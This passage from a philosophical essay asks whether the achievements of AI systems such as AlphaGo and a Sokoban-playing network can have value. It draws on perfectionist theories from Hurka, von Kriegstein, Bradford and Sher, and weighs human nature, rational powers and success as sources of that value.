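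Hurka could himself add the condition that achievements have value only if the achiever has experiences. He already considers a similar restriction, the view that an evil goal cancels the value its achievement would otherwise have. The new condition would make his theory less formal, and he would need to explain why achievement, if it is good apart from pleasure and desire, has value only when the achiever is capable of them. Still, this condition underlies the most serious objection to the worth of machine achievement. The replies to that objection give much stronger reasons to think the system has intentions than to think its success has value.

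### Does the value depend on being human?

Some theories base value on human nature, and even a conscious machine would not be human. Hurka's 1993 book belongs to this tradition. Von Kriegstein explains that such theories start from the principle that it is good for humans to develop and exercise the capacities central to their nature. They then have to say which capacities are central and what it means to exercise them well. Hurka chose capacities *essential* to humans, meaning roughly that nothing could lack them and still be human. He included rationality, and he derived the value of knowledge from theoretical rationality.

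This principle covers only humans, so it neither includes nor excludes machines. A property essential to humans can belong to other things too. Humans necessarily have bodies, for example, but so do stones. A machine could therefore be rational without making rationality any less essential to humans.

One way to extend the principle to machines is to say that each thing does well by exercising what is essential to *its* kind. The essential capacity of a Go program might then be playing Go, and that of a thermostat might be keeping a room warm, so the thermostat would have a good of its own. Critics already object that theories based on human nature assign value to exercising some capacities that seem worthless, and this extension would make the problem much worse. The other way is to say that anything that exercises rationality does something good. This avoids the problem, but human nature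 then no longer explains the value.

Bradford, as von Kriegstein reports, instead identifies the relevant capacities as those that nearly all humans inevitably exercise and that seem worth exercising. A capacity can meet both conditions even if machines have it too, so Bradford's test alone doesn't support the argument in *Artificial achievements* that AlphaGo's victory might be worthless.

Excluding machines because their achievements seem worthless would be circular. Von Kriegstein quotes the perfectionist George Sher, who warns that we can't explain an activity's value by a fundamental capacity if we count the capacity as fundamental only because exercising it is valuable. For an independent test, imagine intelligent aliens who planned for centuries to restore a dying ocean, and cared about it. We would surely think they had achieved something good, whatever their biology. If so, the value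 doesn't depend on being human, and machines can't be excluded simply for not being human.

In his lectures, Hurka rests the value of complex achievements partly on rational powers, and whether only humans have these powers doesn't matter in itself. He also thinks a good can be widely shared, since a minimum amount of pleasure in every human life would still be good. If distinctiveness did matter, inventing a rational machine would immediately make human reasoning less valuable, which is hard to believe. On this later view, a machine qualifies if it has the powers, which include organizing goals in several levels, pursuing goals that extend far into the future, and grasping a complex pattern as a single unit. The Sokoban network has a little of the first, since its pushes serve the goal of getting a box to a target. AlphaGo may have something like the third but shows little sign of the first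 two.

Rational powers can't account for all of an achievement's value, because success matters too. Von Kriegstein points out that the Wright brothers' local newspaper praised their grit and persistence, but above all their success. In his lectures, Hurka suggests that success has value because someone who achieves a goal makes the world match her mind. He says she does this more if her goal includes more of the world. This explanation doesn't depend on human nature, so it applies to a machine as well as to a person, provided the machine has a goal in mind for the world to match.
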